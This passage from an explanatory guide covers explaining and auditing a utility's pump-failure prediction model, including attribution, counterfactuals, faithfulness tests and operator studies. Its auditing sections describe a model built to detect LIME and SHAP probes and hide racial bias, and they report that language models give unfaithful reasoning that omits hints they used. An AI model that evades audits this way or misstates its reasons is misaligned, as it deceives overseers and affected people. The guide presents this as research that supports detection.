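| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two averages sum to 0.60, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Shapley values always add up in this way, but LIME's weights may not. The calculation also splits equally the extra 0.20 that appears only when both readings are high, so vibration gets its own 0.30 plus 0.10, and temperature gets its own 0.10 plus 0.10. An operator who sees only 0.40 and 0.20 cannot tell that the readings interacted.

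For any number of features n, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their actual values. Forty readings produce over a trillion combinations, so SHAP, the most common software for this, usually estimates the values from a sample. For models made of decision trees there is a faster exact method.

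The operator should also know which baseline was chosen. Suppose the utility compared this pump with others running hot in the same heatwave, instead of with normal pumps. The baseline would then be 0.20, and the method would attribute the whole rise of 0.50 to vibration and none to temperature. Both answers are correct, because they compare the pump with different pumps. The method may also have to score combinations that never occur, such as a pump that is switched off but vibrating, and the model's output for these means little.

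Attribution suits an operator who is about to investigate and wants to know which reading to check first. It works with almost any model and takes little effort to add. It is less useful for learning how the model behaves in general. Koike plotted SHAP values for a model that predicted who survived the Titanic and found that the same value of a feature could have quite different effects for different passengers. The plots did not show which other features were responsible for the differences.

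### Asking what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is an applicant who would have got a loan if they had owed $1,000 less. Software finds one by searching for the closest input on the other side of the decision threshold. The software's designers have to decide how to measure closeness, since a degree of temperature and a millimetre per second of vibration have no common unit. They also have to exclude changes that make no sense, such as making a pump younger.

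Suppose the utility's system recommends a shutdown when the score reaches 0.50. The pump with both readings high scores 0.70, so the system recommends stopping it. The pump would score 0.20 if only its temperature were high and 0.40 if only its vibration were high, so returning either reading to normal would reverse the recommendation.

The attribution rates vibration as twice as important as temperature, whereas the counterfactuals show that the shutdown needed both readings to be high. Both results are true because the attribution divides the rise in the score among the readings, while a counterfactual shows only whether the score ends up above or below 0.50. Without the high vibration the score falls by 0.50, and without the high temperature it falls by 0.30. Either change is enough to prevent the shutdown, since any fall of more than 0.20 takes the score below 0.50.

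Moving the threshold makes the difference clearer. The attribution stays at 0.40 and 0.20 throughout, but the counterfactuals change:

| Threshold for shutdown | If only vibration returned to normal (score 0.20) | If only temperature returned to normal (score 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Continue | Continue |
| 0.30 | Continue | Shut down |
| 0.15 | Shut down | Shut down |

An operator who sees only one of the two explanations could make a mistake. Suppose the operator knows that this pump's temperature sensor tends to read too high. The attribution assigns only a third of the rise to temperature, so the operator might think the faulty sensor hardly matters. The counterfactual shows that the sensor alone could have caused the shutdown, which is a good reason to check the pump by hand before stopping it.

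Counterfactuals are short and need no knowledge of statistics, so they suit an operator who has to justify a decision. They can also help meet legal duties to explain. Their main weakness is that a single decision may have many counterfactuals. The software has to pick which to show, and the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another. Rudin adds that counterfactuals do not help the operator take into account information outside the database.

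A counterfactual also describes the model, not the pump. If an engineer cooled the casing with a fan, the score would drop to 0.40 and the recommendation would change to "continue", but the fan would not repair a worn bearing.

### Showing similar past cases

The system can also show the operator earlier cases that resemble the current one, with their outcomes. Software measures how far the current readings are from those of every stored case and returns the nearest few. The utility's screen might list the ten most similar pumps and show that engineers found worn bearings in seven of them. The operator can then look up what the engineers saw and compare it with this pump.

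A nearest-neighbour model bases its prediction on these cases, so showing them explains the output directly. If a neural network made the recommendation and separate software looked up the cases afterwards, they are useful evidence about the pump but may have little to do with how the network reached its recommendation.

Using a nearest-neighbour model can reduce accuracy. In the comparison by Erickson and colleagues, these models came last, and even their best version is expected to beat the default random forest only about 14% of the time. A carefully designed one can do much better on a suitable task. In *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025) built three systems to predict how many more flights a simulated aircraft engine would last. The typical error was 13.5 flights for a deep learning system and 14.2 for one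 that matched each engine to similar past engines. The gap was wider on a measure that penalises late warnings more heavily, where the deep learning system scored 270 and the matching system 409 (lower is better). This second measure is more relevant to a utility that mainly fears missing a failing pump.

The method depends on good records. At the utility, past cases would contain the errors in the inspection data, and a new type of pump would have no close matches. The screen should therefore show how similar each past case is to the current one, so that an operator can see when even the closest match is poor.

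### Heat maps for images

For a system that reads images, a heat map colours the areas that most affected the output. One way to make it is to cover a small patch of the image, run the model again and record how far the score drops. Repeating this over a 20 by 20 grid of patches takes 400 runs. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is much quicker but requires access to the model's internals.

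A heat map suits an operator who has to find the right place to look, such as a radiologist checking an X-ray or an engineer looking for a crack in a photograph of a pump casing. It can also show that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which identified the type of X-ray machine. A heat map that highlighted the word would have revealed this.

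Heat maps show which area of an image a model relied on, but not how the model interpreted that area. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it is a flute, and they look essentially the same. Demonstrations usually show only the map for the correct answer, so buyers should ask to see the maps for wrong answers too.

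### Stating how confident the system is

An operator may need only a confidence figure to decide which recommendations to check, even though it doesn't explain them. Many models already produce a score between 0 and 1. Developers can treat this score as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the pumps scored 0.70 turn out to be failing. To check this, developers group past cases by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its pumps that failed. If the two differ, developers can fit a correction on fresh data.

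If the scores for the utility's 180 monthly "shut down" recommendations averaged 0.70, the system would be overconfident. Operators reading those scores on the screen would expect 126 failing pumps instead of the actual 100.

Good scores help most with the 820 "continue" recommendations. If operators inspected the 120 highest-scoring pumps and found 12 of the 20 failing ones, that would be about four times as many as they would find by inspecting 120 at random. The 12 is hypothetical, and the utility would have to measure the real number.

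Stated confidence is easy to display, but someone has to recheck the calibration whenever the model or the pumps change. When someone asks a language model how sure it is, the model generates a percentage as text, so developers have to test that percentage against outcomes like any other score.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write an explanation of its own recommendation or another model's in ordinary sentences. These explanations are easy to read and developers can add them in an afternoon, so it is tempting to use them for every purpose.

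A language model writes an explanation of its own recommendation the way it writes any other text, one small piece at a time, choosing each piece to fit what came before. If it has already answered "shut down", an explanation about worn bearings fits well, but this process doesn't ensure that the explanation describes how the model produced the answer. Developers can ask for the reasons before the answer so that the reasons can influence it, but the text may still leave out something that affected the answer.

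A language model that explains another model's output receives figures such as Shapley values and turns them into sentences. It could correctly write that vibration accounts for two-thirds of the rise in risk, then add that the bearing is worn, even though nothing in its input shows this. For a pump with two readings, a fixed template would explain the output without the risk of adding unsupported claims. A language model is more useful when the reasons are in long and varied records, such as ten years of maintenance notes. It should then cite the exact entry behind each reason so that the operator can check it.

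This kind of explanation suits an operator who has to write to a household or a manager and knows enough to correct the draft. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to override a recommendation, because the reasons given for a wrong recommendation can read just as well as those given for a right one.

### What operators ask for

Operators seem to want accuracy first. Heinrich and colleagues recruited people with experience in industrial maintenance or engineering through an online platform in April 2020. Participants compared system qualities in pairs, and the researchers converted these choices into weights of 0.61 for performance, 0.21 for effort (such as the skill needed to set up the system) and 0.18 for transparency. The results cover 120 people, although the methods section mentions only 83 who completed the study.

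These weights come from participants who were choosing which system to adopt, and it is reasonable to want an accurate one. The utility's operators don't get that choice and need to find the mistakes of the system they already have. The weights therefore do not show that explanations are unimportant to someone using the system.

Within transparency, people in the study preferred a graph explaining one prediction (weight 0.76) to an account of how the whole model works (0.24). People with medium expertise gave the overall account more weight (0.32) than beginners (0.23) or experts (0.14) did. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that people with medium expertise want to deepen their understanding, while experts only need something to check their own judgement against. The study included only 24 experts, so this pattern needs confirming.

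Overall, participants valued the system that matched similar past engines almost as highly as the deep learning system, with scores of 0.34 and 0.36. They ranked the graphs from a third system highest. That system sorted engines into broad states of health and then applied rules to them. Its typical error was 21.2 flights, by far the largest of the three. A utility that let operators choose a system by its display could therefore end up with the least accurate one.

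Simkute (2024) reviewed earlier research in her University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, and found that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. In one study she cites, physicians wanted the historical cases they normally reasoned from, and explanations without those cases just added to the workload. In others, experts ignored explanations that repeated what they already knew or lacked medical detail. Interviews at 30 organisations suggested that this happens partly because explanation tools mainly served the engineers debugging the model.

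Simkute also interviewed scientists who used AI software in biological research. They had not used any explanation features, and several were still struggling to get the software to run. One preferred to check a few results by eye, which did not take long, and checked more if those looked wrong. Another thought confidence percentages would help, but expected an explanation to be useful only if it was very simple. Neither felt they needed to understand how the model worked internally.

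The scientists' software already had a slider that highlighted only results with at least 90% confidence, but they did not know about it. When Simkute asked where users could learn about it, the head of the development team looked through the training booklet and found that it was not there. A second developer tried to demonstrate the confidence display and could not get it to work. An assessor should therefore sit down with an operator and ask them to bring up the explanation for a real case before concluding that operators do not want one.

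## Checking that an explanation matches what the model did

An explanation can make sense to the operator but be wrong about how the model reached its output. People tend to judge an explanation by whether it fits what they already know. Suppose the utility's model recommends stopping a harbour pump mainly because its training records contain many faults at the harbour. If the screen gives high vibration as the reason, an engineer will probably believe it, because high vibration is a good reason to stop a pump.

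Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness (whether it matches what the model did) and its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable). Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. The assessor has to experiment on the model to measure faithfulness, because asking the utility's operators whether an explanation makes sense would measure only plausibility.

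An assessor would run the four checks below in order. The second requires access to the model's weights, so if the utility bought its model, the supplier may have to carry out that check.

### Changing the readings in the explanation

For the pump that scored 0.70, the Shapley values were 0.40 for vibration and 0.20 for temperature. To check them, the assessor resets one reading at a time to normal and reruns the model. The score falls by 0.50 when vibration is reset and by 0.30 when temperature is reset, which confirms that vibration matters more. The drops exceed the Shapley values because the readings interact, so the assessor should compare the order and direction of the effects, not their exact size.

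The assessor also needs to compare the top-ranked readings with random ones. If changing the three top-ranked readings on 100 pumps moves the scores no more than changing three random readings, the explanations are no better than random lists.

This check can expose a misleading explanation even when the software has calculated it correctly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two inputs and these outputs:

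| | Second input is 0 | Second input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input is 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case being explained, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. Changing the first input raises the output to 1.5, while changing the second leaves it at 1. Yet SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. Fixing the first input at 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already fixed at 1. These two effects cancel out, so the first input scores 0. An operator would conclude that the first input did not matter, even though it is the only one that can change the output on its own.

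Choosing the replacement value is difficult because a "normal" vibration reading may not occur together with the pump's other readings. Taking the value from a similar real pump reduces this problem. Hooker and colleagues proposed instead removing the top-ranked features and retraining the model to see how much worse it gets. This avoids impossible combinations of readings, but it tests a new model. If a second sensor carries the same information, the retrained model will use that one and lose little accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the first.

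### Randomising the model

If someone replaces a model's weights with random numbers and the explanation stays the same, that explanation cannot have described what the model learned in training.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to heat maps for images. They randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new images, so a faithful map should have looked quite different from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

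Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, but the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

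Adebayo and colleagues found that the heat maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model or training data. This would be a serious problem for a utility that photographs pump casings. A crack is an edge, so a heat map that only traced edges would highlight it even if the model had relied on something else, and an engineer would find the map convincing.

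The assessor can run the shuffled-label test on the pump model too. If vibration still ranks first in most explanations after training on shuffled failure records, the explanations reflect something other than what the model learned about failures. Passing the test is weaker evidence because it shows only that the explanations depend on the model in some way.

### Altering the input slightly

LIME and SHAP usually work from random samples, so the assessor should first run the explanation twice on the same case. If the two results differ, the software needs more samples. The assessor then makes a change too small to matter, such as raising vibration from 9.0 to 9.1 mm per second, and compares both the score and the explanation. If the score stays the same but the main reason changes, that is a warning sign that the explanation is unreliable. If the score jumps as well, the new explanation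 may be accurate, and the problem lies in the model.

*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) presents a protocol that measures the stability of SHAP explanations separately for different groups and identifies which features drive the shifts. This matters for lenders and employers because a model could treat two groups alike while one of them gets less reliable explanations.

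Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation matches what the model did. A method that always gives vibration as the reason is perfectly stable, and the heat maps that failed Adebayo's test stayed the same when they should have changed.

### Comparing two methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one of them (84%) had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them said the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and they looked instead at whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their direction.

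Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose LIME ranks vibration, temperature and age as the main reasons for stopping a pump, and SHAP ranks vibration, flow and temperature. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only vibration has the same position in both rankings, so rank agreement is 1/3.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about US defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave rankings that ran in opposite directions. Disagreement was generally worse on news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

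Practitioners had no good way to settle these conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations, in 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements people relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false, because the methods may use different baselines or measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods work in nearly the same way. For instance, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The comparison is most useful for finding cases on which to repeat the first check.

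### A biased model with harmless explanations

A dishonest supplier could design a model to pass the checks described so far, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of a record, many of which look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these copies. Their model decided real cases purely by race or sex, but switched to a harmless feature whenever the detector recognised an altered copy.

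The table gives the share of test cases in which this trick moved the main reason away from race or sex.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless behaviour depended on two features. Attempts to fool it succeeded 67% of the time on the first dataset and 71% on the second. The version built to fool SHAP also matched the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases, while the version built to fool LIME matched all of them.

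An assessor could have caught these models without any explanation method, by comparing the decisions for different groups on real records.

### Formal limits on attribution

Several groups have since proved that some of these failures occur even when the software works correctly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that give each feature a value. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and the methods treat features separately when the model does. The researchers proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only these values cannot in general do better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. A value of zero also does not mean that the feature has no effect, and they cite a study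 of clinical trials that wrongly drew that conclusion about eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero.

The proof covers the worst case, in which nothing else is known about the model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They propose testing the model directly. For example, the utility can run the model at 20 vibration levels, keeping the other readings fixed, to learn whether lower vibration would reverse a shutdown.

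Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked what an explanation of one case reveals about the model's output in others. Many possible models fit the output that the operator has seen, and the researchers call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways those models could treat other cases. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the model can be any smooth function, however sharply it bends, and SHAP is uninformative if the model can be a decision tree of any size. Both become informative for simple models, such as shallow trees or functions that change slowly.

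An operator can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct counterfactual. If told that the system would let a pump run at a vibration of 6 mm per second, an operator will assume that it would also let the pump run at 5, but a complicated model might recommend a shutdown at 5. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes pairing each counterfactual with a card that gives an interpretation valid for the model in use.

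*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it orders every feature. For example, if two sensors on the same bearing give almost the same readings, the model may rely on the left sensor after one training run and the right after the next, with equal accuracy, and a faithful ranking will swap them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

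Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which cut reversals to below 1%, and reporting a tie where the order remains unclear. It would be sensible to tell an engineer that the two sensors are tied. But if the utility runs only one of those models, the average may not describe that model.

A faithful explanation can also list a reading that gives no information about the fault. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) summarises evidence that popular methods systematically credit features unrelated to what the model predicts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature salience* that explanations depend more on how prominent a feature is than on how informative it is. The model may still use some of these features. The pump model, for example, could subtract room temperature from casing temperature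 to estimate how much heat the bearing produces. Room temperature would then affect the score, although by itself it gives no information about the bearing.

These theorems limit what anyone can conclude from an explanation alone. They do not show that a particular explanation is false, and the assessor can still test it by running the model.

### Reasons written by a language model

Language models need different tests because they give their reasons in sentences, which may contain no numbers to compare with a score. In the hint experiment, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. When the answer changes to B with the hint, they check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with showing that models can justify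 an answer at length even when it came from a superficial cue in the prompt.

Later experiments tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three such models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. The study used only hints about the user's opinion, but the type of hint seems to matter a great deal. When Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

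An explanation that omits a hint the model used can mislead an operator even when the hint is correct. Suppose an engineer's note correctly says that a bearing has failed, and the model follows the note but cites only sensor readings. The operator reads the note and the model's explanation and counts the engineer's opinion twice, as if two independent sources agreed.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. An assessor could similarly ask whether pump 14 is in worse condition than pump 15, and then whether pump 15 is in worse condition than pump 14. If the model answers yes both times and gives different reasons for each answer, something other than those reasons probably produced the answers. In the paper, reasoning models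 did better but were still not entirely faithful.

These models are all old now, and the results differ so much between hints that the utility should test the model it uses. It can reuse the paired-case test, in which the language model dropped 14 of its 40 warnings when given an irrelevant risk score. About two of the 14 would have disappeared by chance, so the score caused about 12. If the model's stated reasons include the score in three cases, they include the real cause in at most three of about 12, or 25%.

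Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answer did not depend on the written reasoning, although the model might also have noticed a mistake and corrected it silently. Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it.

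### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Someone who disagrees with a decision may be unable to use its explanation to prove a mistake, even if the explanation passes every check. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular methods cannot provide this proof, even together with sound common sense. They examine counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that finds a rule under which similar cases nearly always get the same decision.

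A loan example illustrates their argument. An applicant's true chance of repaying is x, and the bank wants to lend to anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x for applicants up to 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above that, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 is refused. The counterfactual shows that somebody at 0.26 would get the loan, and she objects that such similar people should get the same decision. She is right, but the mistake was approving the other applicant, since both are below 0.5.

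Likewise, an explanation that contradicts common sense shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the case, as most models do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about using counterfactuals to have a decision revoked.

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision:

- Equally good models disagree about the case. If 70 of 100 such models recommend stopping a pump and 30 recommend continuing, at least 30 must be wrong. A utility that picked its model from them at random has at least a 30% chance of having a wrong answer for this pump.
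- The model used an incorrect input, and the correct one would change the decision.
- The model left out information that would change the decision.

The argument is convincing about proof, but an operator often needs a clue about where to look. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a casing temperature of 95°C, which pushes the score over the threshold. A faithful explanation lists temperature as a main reason. An operator who knows that the sensor reads high checks the pump with a hand thermometer, finds 60°C, runs the model again with that figure and gets "continue". The thermometer supplied the proof, but without the explanation the operator would have had forty readings to check. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error near the case can be a starting point for a challenge, though a weak one.

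A faithful explanation of a wrong decision is useful to someone who knows the field and can check the facts. It is much less useful to a loan applicant who cannot see her data or rerun the model. It can even mislead an expert. If roadworks are shaking a healthy pump, "high vibration" is a faithful explanation of a wrong recommendation, and an operator who doesn't know about the roadworks may find it persuasive. Tests with people are needed to measure how often operators notice such mistakes.

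### When an explanation fails a check

If explanations fail the check, the utility should remove them from the operator's screen and leave the readings and a calibrated confidence figure until it has better explanations. The recommendation itself may still be correct.

If changing the listed readings barely affects the score, the assessor should first check the baseline and the replacement values, either of which could be at fault. If a method's output stays much the same after randomisation, the method is unsuitable for any case and the utility should replace it.

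When small changes to the input alter the explanation, taking more samples may be enough to stabilize it. If two correlated sensors keep swapping places in the explanation, the screen can show them as one reason. If the model's score is erratic, the operator should see a warning that the case is borderline, and the developers should investigate.

Two explanation methods may disagree only because they use different baselines. If their baselines are the same, the assessor should run the model on the disputed reading instead of trusting the more familiar method. A language model that fails the hint test can still draft letters for an engineer to correct, but operators should treat the reasons it gives as claims about the pump to be checked.

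If no explanation method passes, the utility can switch to an interpretable model or let operators change readings and see the new score. Either way, it should keep the test cases and rerun them after each retraining, because an explanation method that worked for the old model may fail for the new one.

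## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

To test whether explanations improve operators' decisions, an assessor must have operators decide cases with and without explanations, then compare their decisions with the correct answers. Checks on the model are not enough, because an explanation can pass all of them without improving decisions. It may contain nothing operators can verify, or it may make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

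### Setting up the test

The test needs three arms. Operators judge some pumps without AI, some with the system's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and its explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used these arms for a task with two possible answers. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but the explanations gave no further benefit. Without the prediction-only arm, the researchers could have attributed the predictions' benefit to the explanations.

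The recommendations must be equally good in both AI arms, and preferably identical. This requires care with a language model, because asking it for step-by-step reasons can change its answer. As a further precaution, the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave the comparison group a text that only restated the system's verdict and its certainty, so every group had something to read.

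Few published experiments test the people who would use the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. The utility should test its own operators, with their usual screens and gauges and the 2.4 minutes they normally have for each recommendation. If it has only a dozen operators, each can judge different pumps in all three arms, in random order, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. However, what an operator learns from one explanation may carry over to the next pump.

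The consequences of a mistake should also be realistic. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed invented creatures from simulated X-rays, first alone and then with a model that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Some had a £1.50 bonus at stake and read that the disease was mild, while others had £4.50 at stake and read that it was life-threatening. Those with more at stake took longer to decide but accepted more of the wrong advice. An exercise without consequences may therefore underestimate how much operators over-rely on a model during a real shift.

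The utility can take its test cases from past recommendations about pumps that engineers chose at random for inspection, since a pump that was never inspected may have a fault the records don't show. The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the system actually made. If the assessor invents a mistake, somebody also has to invent its explanation, and operators may not respond to that as they would to a real one.

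The assessor has to know how many recommendations are wrong but should not tell the operators. At the utility's normal error rate of 10%, each arm needs 810 cases to include 81 wrong recommendations, which takes about 32 hours of operators' time. Raising the error rate to 30% reduces this to 270 cases and 11 hours, but operators may notice the errors and become more suspicious than they would be at work. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the test at 30%, then a shorter round at 10% to see whether operators behave differently.

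Operators should see the recommendation at the same point in the task as they would at work. Many researchers instead ask for an answer both before and after showing the recommendation, as in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. This shows when advice changes somebody's mind, but answering first can change how people treat the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a version that reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so researchers can measure the effect of each within the same decision.

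The software should also record whether operators open the explanation and how long they look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. They had little reason to keep reading, because the case was the easiest one and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. If explanations have no effect in the utility's test, the utility can use these records to help determine whether operators found them useless or never read them.

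### Counting acceptance and rejection separately

The two main results are the share of correct recommendations that operators accept and the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. The assessor should calculate both for each arm and, at the utility, separately for "shut down" and "continue" recommendations. In a task with more than two possible answers, such as diagnosis, the assessor must also count correct final decisions, because people can replace one wrong answer with another.

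The arm without AI shows how much of the overreliance comes from deferring to the system. Suppose operators accept 70 of the system's 100 wrong recommendations, but would have misjudged 50 of those 100 pumps on their own. If those 50 pumps are among the 70, the system misled operators about only 20 pumps. Operators need better information about the pumps to avoid the other 50 mistakes, and making them more sceptical of the system might not help.

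Researchers who record people's answers before showing them the system's have names for these quantities. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a correct first answer when the system gives a wrong one. Here it would be 30 out of 50, or 60%. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people drop a wrong first answer when the system gives the right one. In Johnson's experiment, the typical participant with little at stake scored 42% on the first measure and 61% on the second, and so was better at taking good advice than at resisting bad advice.

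Evaluators need to count operators' correct decisions as well as ask whether the explanations helped, because an explanation can make people more confident but less accurate. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model was wrong, adding an explanation raised their confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while their accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

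### How many wrong cases the test needs

Suppose the assessor expects operators to accept about 70% of wrong recommendations, and wants to know the true rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of wrong cases needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 81

With only 20 cases where the system is wrong, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. If an operator accepted 70% of the system's mistakes in the test, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

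The formula assumes that the 81 judgements are independent, but judgements by one operator tend to resemble each other. A common correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong cases each operator judges and ρ is the correlation between one operator's judgements. With ten wrong cases per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the assessor needs 81 × 1.9, or about 154 judgements.

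Judgements about the same pump resemble each other too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on used-car prices, found that accuracy varied widely between cars but, beyond chance, hardly at all between people. Having 81 operators judge one misleading pump would therefore reveal very little about how they judge other pumps, so it is better to use many.

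Comparing two arms takes far more cases than estimating one rate. The assessor needs about 290 independent wrong cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 70% to 80%. With 81 in each arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so a 10-point rise could easily be due to chance.

This creates a bias in favour of explanations. At the utility's normal error rate, a test with 81 wrong recommendations also has 729 right ones, which is enough to detect a rise in the acceptance of right recommendations from 95% to 98%. The utility could therefore find a statistically significant benefit on right recommendations and "no significant effect" on wrong ones, even if operators had started to miss many more of the system's mistakes. The assessor should report the margin for wrong recommendations, whether or not the difference is significant.

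### More right decisions, fewer errors caught

Suppose the utility runs a test large enough to settle these questions and scales the results to 1,000 pumps. The figures are again invented.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 900) | – | 855 (95%) | 882 (98%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 100) | – | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) |
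| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | – | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) |
| Right decisions (of 1,000) | 800 | 885 | 902 |

Without explanations, as in the earlier example, operators make 885 right decisions, fewer than the system's 900, because their overrides add more errors than they remove. With explanations, they override only 18 right recommendations instead of 45 and make 902 right decisions, slightly more than the system.

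The operators are there to catch the system's mistakes, but the explanations have made them more willing to agree with it, and they now catch 20 mistakes instead of 30. Agreeing more often still raises accuracy, because the system is usually right. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and let people and AI together outperform either alone.

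The gain also depends on the system staying that accurate. Explanations raise operators' acceptance of right recommendations by 3 percentage points and lower their rejection of wrong ones by 10. If those effects stay the same, explanations reduce errors only when the system is right more than about 77% of the time (10/13). Suppose the utility installs a new type of pump, and the system's recommendations for those pumps are right only about 70% of the time. Explanations would then cause about nine extra errors per 1,000 decisions about those pumps, at a time when the utility most needs its operators to notice that something is wrong.

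An assessor who raises the share of wrong recommendations in the test can also misjudge how explanations affect accuracy. If half of the recommendations were wrong, explanations would appear to reduce accuracy by 3.5 points. The assessor should instead apply the two measured rates to the real mix of 900 right and 100 wrong recommendations. Even if explanations then raise the number of right decisions from 885 to 902, they may increase overall harm if the additional missed errors involve failing pumps, so the utility still has to weigh the consequences of each outcome.

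### Radiologists and used-car buyers

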